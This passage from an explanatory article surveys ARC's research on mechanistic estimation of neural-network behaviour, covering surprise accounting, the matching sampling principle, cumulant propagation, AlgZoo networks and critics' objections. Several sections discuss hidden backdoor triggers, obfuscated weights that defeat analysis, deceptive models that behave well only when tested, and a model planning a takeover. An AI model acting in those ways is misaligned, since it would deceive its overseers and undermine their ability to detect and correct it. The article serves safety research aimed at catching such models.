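The estimator doesn't show that estimates take less computation, either. The computation it needs also grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, if the model's width grows in proportion, because it multiplies out the weight matrices in full. (Gross and colleagues count the width separately, so even their "sub-cubic" proofs include multiplications of this size.) The proofs that used the least computation were so loose because they had to bound the noise in those matrices without multiplying them, a problem the estimator avoids. Sampling also works well on a model this small. ARC has since produced estimates more efficiently than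 sampling does, though for wide networks with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

### Structure that an estimate can miss

Unlike a valid proof, an estimate can fail because of structure that nobody has noticed. If every pair of the 10,000 errors in the sum has a correlation of just 1%, the typical total rises from 100e to about 1,000e, as large as the number that was supposed to exceed it.

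Wu gives a more extreme example, estimating the number of completed Sudoku grids. There are 9^81 ways to fill the grid with digits, and each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes must contain every digit once. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003, which would suggest that no valid grid exists. Starting instead from the arrangements in which every box is valid, and then treating the rows and columns as independent, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21. Both estimates follow from correct observations about Sudoku, but one cannot tell from the calculations how far off they are.

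For security, even an accurate estimate may not be enough. Gross gave Filan the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. A proof of this would also show that no attacker can run arbitrary code through the browser, because that code could print documents without a click. Knowing only that unrequested printing is very rare would not rule out such attacks.

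Someone could also hide structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means rewriting a program, without changing its behavior, so that no efficient analysis can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. ARC accepts that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights in this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. Wu adds that in some settings, an attacker can give an image classifier or similar model a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its output, and no efficient search can detect it. Obfuscation would probably defeat a search for short proofs as well, but researchers would know that the search had failed because they would have no useful bound, whereas an estimator would still return a number.

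ARC plans to address this by building the explanation while the network trains. The weights start out random, so at first there is nothing to explain, and each training step changes them only slightly. Wu suggests that a single step may be unable to install a whole backdoor because it aims only at immediate improvement. Anyone with a full record of training might also be able to spot the step that created the backdoor's secret key.

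He would also settle for an explanation that covers only the structure the model relies on. Suppose one part of a network rarely outputs 1 and training never meaningfully changed it. The model probably has no strategy that depends on exactly how often this happens, so a rough guess is good enough. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher who became sceptical of the programme, describes a similar plan, in which an algorithm with a fixed compute budget would build the explanation bit by bit, guided by a measure of how important each thing is to explain.

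ARC does not yet know how to find structure and feed it into an estimator. In 2026, ARC's *Mike's-Eye View* reported that ARC had no non-trivial example of this that it fully understood, and called continued failure to find one "a huge red flag".

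## How explanations are graded, and where ARC parts from interpretability

A computer can search for explanations only if it has a score to rank them by. Gross and colleagues graded proofs by length and tightness, but tightness doesn't apply in the same sense to an estimate that may err in either direction. ARC grades estimates in two ways. Surprise accounting uses a single unit to measure both the size of an explanation and what it leaves unexplained. The other method compares how far off an estimate is with how much computation the estimate took.

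### Surprise accounting

Surprise is measured in bits. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so correctly calling one fair coin flip carries one bit and calling ten in a row carries ten. ARC adds the surprise in the explanation (how often something in it just happened to work out) to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half uses seven AND or OR gates to combine all eight inputs into one value, the bottom half does the same with its own seven gates, and a final gate combines the two values. NOT gates, which flip a value, are placed seemingly at random. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, and the task is to explain why.

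- **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
- **The final gate is an OR.** This costs 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so each TRUE now carries only log2(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The total falls to 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
- **The NOT gates follow a pattern.** Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers both do or neither does. Checking all 15 pairs costs 15 bits. Paired values therefore start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the gates are random, the correlation halves at each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the expected share of TRUE outputs from 75% to 78.125%. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.
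- **The AND and OR gates follow one too.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs costs 7 bits. The bottom half now always gives the opposite of the top half, and an OR of any value and its opposite is TRUE. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The last explanation is a proof, though a good explanation need not be one. ARC knows that this one can't be improved much, because whoever built the circuit chose the top half at random and derived the bottom half from it. When an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, ARC sees no reason to expect a better explanation and calls this full understanding. By this standard, even a lookup table can explain how a network recalls memorised facts, as long as no other explanation scores lower.

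ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, which also trains the networks, through small successive improvements. The circuit shows why this may be difficult. The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to specify and saves 15.08, so it hardly improves the score, yet the final step is useless without it. Finding the AND–OR pattern first would raise the total to 114.25 bits, because that pattern gives no information about the output until the NOT gates are known. A search that accepted only improvements would therefore reject it.

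### The matching sampling principle

ARC has increasingly turned to its other measure, which is easier to work with. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², where ε is a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 means 10,000 runs, which gives a typical error of half a percentage point for an output that is "yes" half the time. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate, given a suitable explanation, can be at least as accurate as sampling in about the same time.

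ARC's *Competing with sampling* states it for a network M with weights θ and two inputs, a context c and a random input x. Let μ(c) be the network's average output over all x in context c, and v(c) the variance. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that for every tolerance ε:

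1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes no more time than some fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. E[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))²] ≤ ε² E[v(c)], where E is an average over random contexts.
3. G is mechanistic.

If the principle concerned a single average, π could simply contain the answer. The context prevents this, because an explanation about as long as the weights has no room for the answers in every context, so it has to describe how the network works.

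Without the third condition, that the estimator be mechanistic, the principle would be trivially true, because random sampling meets the first two. ARC's researchers say they have strong enough opinions about which estimators count as mechanistic to guide their work, but nobody can prove the full principle until someone formally defines "mechanistic".

ARC's reasoning is roughly as follows. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple argument gives an estimate that it outputs 1 half the time, when the true share is 49%. Around 10,000 samples would reveal the difference, and something in the circuit must account for a gap that large. Some gates may share inputs, in which case π can record this and the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π lists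 the bits that matter and the estimator checks the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it assumes 50% for the rest and does slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC conjectures only that estimates can match sampling in general, though it expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### Wide networks with random weights

In May 2026 ARC beat sampling on randomly initialised, untrained multilayer perceptrons. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts with a description of the input distribution and works out how each layer changes it, without running the network. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance (or, for two neurons, the covariance), and the third measures lopsidedness. For a bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero.

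Suppose the sum entering a neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Replacing the negative values with zero gives a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and a variance of about 0.34, both calculated from a formula. The next layer multiplies these outputs by its weights and adds them up, and the cumulants of the new sums follow from those of the outputs. In a wide random network, each sum has many small contributions, which keeps it close to a bell curve, so the algorithm can concentrate on the largest departures from that curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but usually makes the estimate more accurate.

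Let n be the number of neurons in each layer. One run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the best version of cumulant propagation takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling over computation budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same squared error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With about as much computation as N samples take, they sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%. N samples would have only a 1% chance of including even one event that rare.

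The method performs worse as networks get deeper, and matching sampling is still an open problem when depth grows in proportion to width. It also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware. Its biggest limitation is that it relies on the weights being random. Training can make particular higher-order departures from the bell curve important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which has not yet been done, would be to update that advice after each training step.

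The guarantee also differs in kind from those in the compact proofs, where Gross and colleagues guaranteed something about each network they examined. ARC's theorem concerns the estimator's squared error averaged over random networks, and guarantees little about any one of them. If one network in a million had an error 1,000 times the typical size, the average squared error would only double. That is a serious gap for safety, because a trained network is not a random draw, and a deceptive one might be among the rare networks with a large error.

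### Small trained networks that resist explanation

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. Researchers have analysed three of these in detail.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
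|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full, at about 40 bits; far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full; roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial; no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest network takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It compares two logits, whose difference is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions of the input plane. In four regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network is right except in a sliver where the inputs are nearly equal, because the two coefficients match to within about one part in 2^11. The width of the sliver gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2^11, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of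 thousands of runs.

This explanation uses 40 bits, of which 14 go to checking the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 to comparing coefficients in the four easy regions, and 22 to the two near-matches. ARC thinks this total plausibly equals the amount of selection that training applied. The researchers also used the analysis to write down weights that make a network of the same size always right.

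Checking region by region becomes infeasible as sequences get longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the 32-parameter network, and ordinary circuit analysis for the 432-parameter network. In the larger network, they found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, and that others compute the largest number with one particular position left out. This is a sensible way to do the task, since leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. A network they built by hand on this principle, with 22 hidden neurons instead of 16, gets 99% right.

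But that accounts for only five of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade version. The approximations also introduce errors that grow as the neurons get more complicated, and the analysis doesn't deal with these errors. So a plausible and partly correct account of the algorithm has not produced a good estimate of how often the network is right. ARC set a public challenge to estimate the network's accuracy mechanistically, with no more squared error than sampling gives for the same amount of computation. Since one estimate might be close by luck, ARC suggests averaging over noisy copies of the network.

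ARC had not met the challenge by August 2026, when Paul Christiano, its newly returned executive director, wrote under *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One commenter there claimed to have done so with a private tool, which put the network's accuracy at 0.953019, exactly matching the Monte Carlo estimate from random sampling. But a sampled accuracy has random error, so an exact match suggests that the tool sorted the mistakes in the same sample into categories instead of predicting their number from the weights. The comment also did not compare error against computation for this network.

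### Full understanding, but not for people

Like "ambitious" interpretability, ARC aims to reverse engineer a network completely. Both would regard the five neurons as a start, but they differ over who the explanation is for. ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'", and treats the hand analysis of AlgZoo as a warm-up for algorithms that would do the analysis.

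Christiano illustrated the difference with a chess-playing network. A person reading a traditional explanation might learn that the network sometimes isn't trying to win. ARC's explanation would never contain the word "trying", but an algorithm could use it to estimate the chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing the games out. That estimate would drop in positions where the network had stopped trying. Similarly, if a model were planning a takeover, nobody would read that in the explanation, but the estimated probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong would rise sharply.

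Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete accounts of models. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had shifted its focus from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI go well. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how they interact, later changed its priorities too. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Investigators also need to work out why models have misbehaved in real incidents.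 These needs would be urgent even if a complete account were possible in the long run.

Not everyone in the field has become more pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture of a well-studied image network made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. If he is right, human-readable interpretability has much better prospects than many feared. ARC would still ask for an estimate, though, and interpreting the five readable neurons in the AlgZoo network did not produce one.

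### Does every behaviour have a findable explanation?

One critic, who spent about three months at ARC, left thinking that the whole agenda rested on a confusion. ARC wanted a single language covering both statistical reasoning and proof. The critic didn't think the success of independence assumptions in both number theory and statistics showed that such a language exists, just as predictable randomness in cats' coats doesn't show that there is a grand theory of statistics and cats.

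In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, the critic partly retracts this after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the "no-coincidence principle". Suppose a circuit with five output bits never produces 00000 on any of its very many possible inputs. A random function would almost certainly produce it somewhere, so the circuit probably has a feature that rules it out, such as a last bit that is always 1. The reasons for such patterns can be statistical or logical. For example, another circuit might search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and output 0 as long as it finds none. Explaining why it always outputs 0 requires knowing whether the hypothesis is true. A complete theory of these reasons would therefore have to include both proof and statistics.

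The critic still expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to fail. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof within a given logical system, and cryptography can hide the reason for a behaviour behind a secret key. The matching sampling principle only requires an explanation to exist, and an explanation could contain the key, so the second problem is less serious for the principle than for anyone who has to find the explanation. ARC therefore also has a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm uses the training process to build the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

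David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that such an algorithm can determine what needs explaining. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. Matolcsi points out that when a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", nothing inside the model explains why, because the model has learned a brute fact about the world. But if the search may accept brute facts, it might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it", and could therefore miss deception.

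Demanding deeper explanations can also misdirect the search for them. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach an explanation of why the model behaves well. In 2025 ARC had no way to direct the search to the parts that matter.

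Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC had once expected to accept some computational facts as brute, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, so an estimator should be able to predict how much a chess network's chances fall when it loses its queen. Only facts about outside data count as brute, and the search should prefer simple ones like "Obama follows Barack" over ones like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. The search should capture all the structure the model has learned, so it doesn't have to choose which questions matter. The estimator can work through the remaining unstructured detail as it gets more compute.

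This plan is clearer and more demanding. It also makes AlgZoo a fairer test, because AlgZoo's networks do purely computational tasks on inputs with a known distribution, so ARC can't blame a failure there on brute facts. The plan also needs a way to describe structure, and ARC's *Mike's-Eye View* calls certain kinds of compression the current best guess.

Christiano's case for optimism comes from the history of mathematics. Mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, so perhaps it can explain those too. He puts the chance of this below 50%. The 432-parameter network is some evidence against it, since researchers have not fully explained the solution that training found, despite considerable effort. However, they worked largely by hand, and Christiano's hope concerns automated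 search.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. To succeed, ARC would have to find explanations, make its methods work for models trained on real-world data, and use the resulting estimates to answer questions that sampling can't, all before broadly superhuman AI makes its own work obsolete. Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before then, and he regards ARC as the most promising single backup. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
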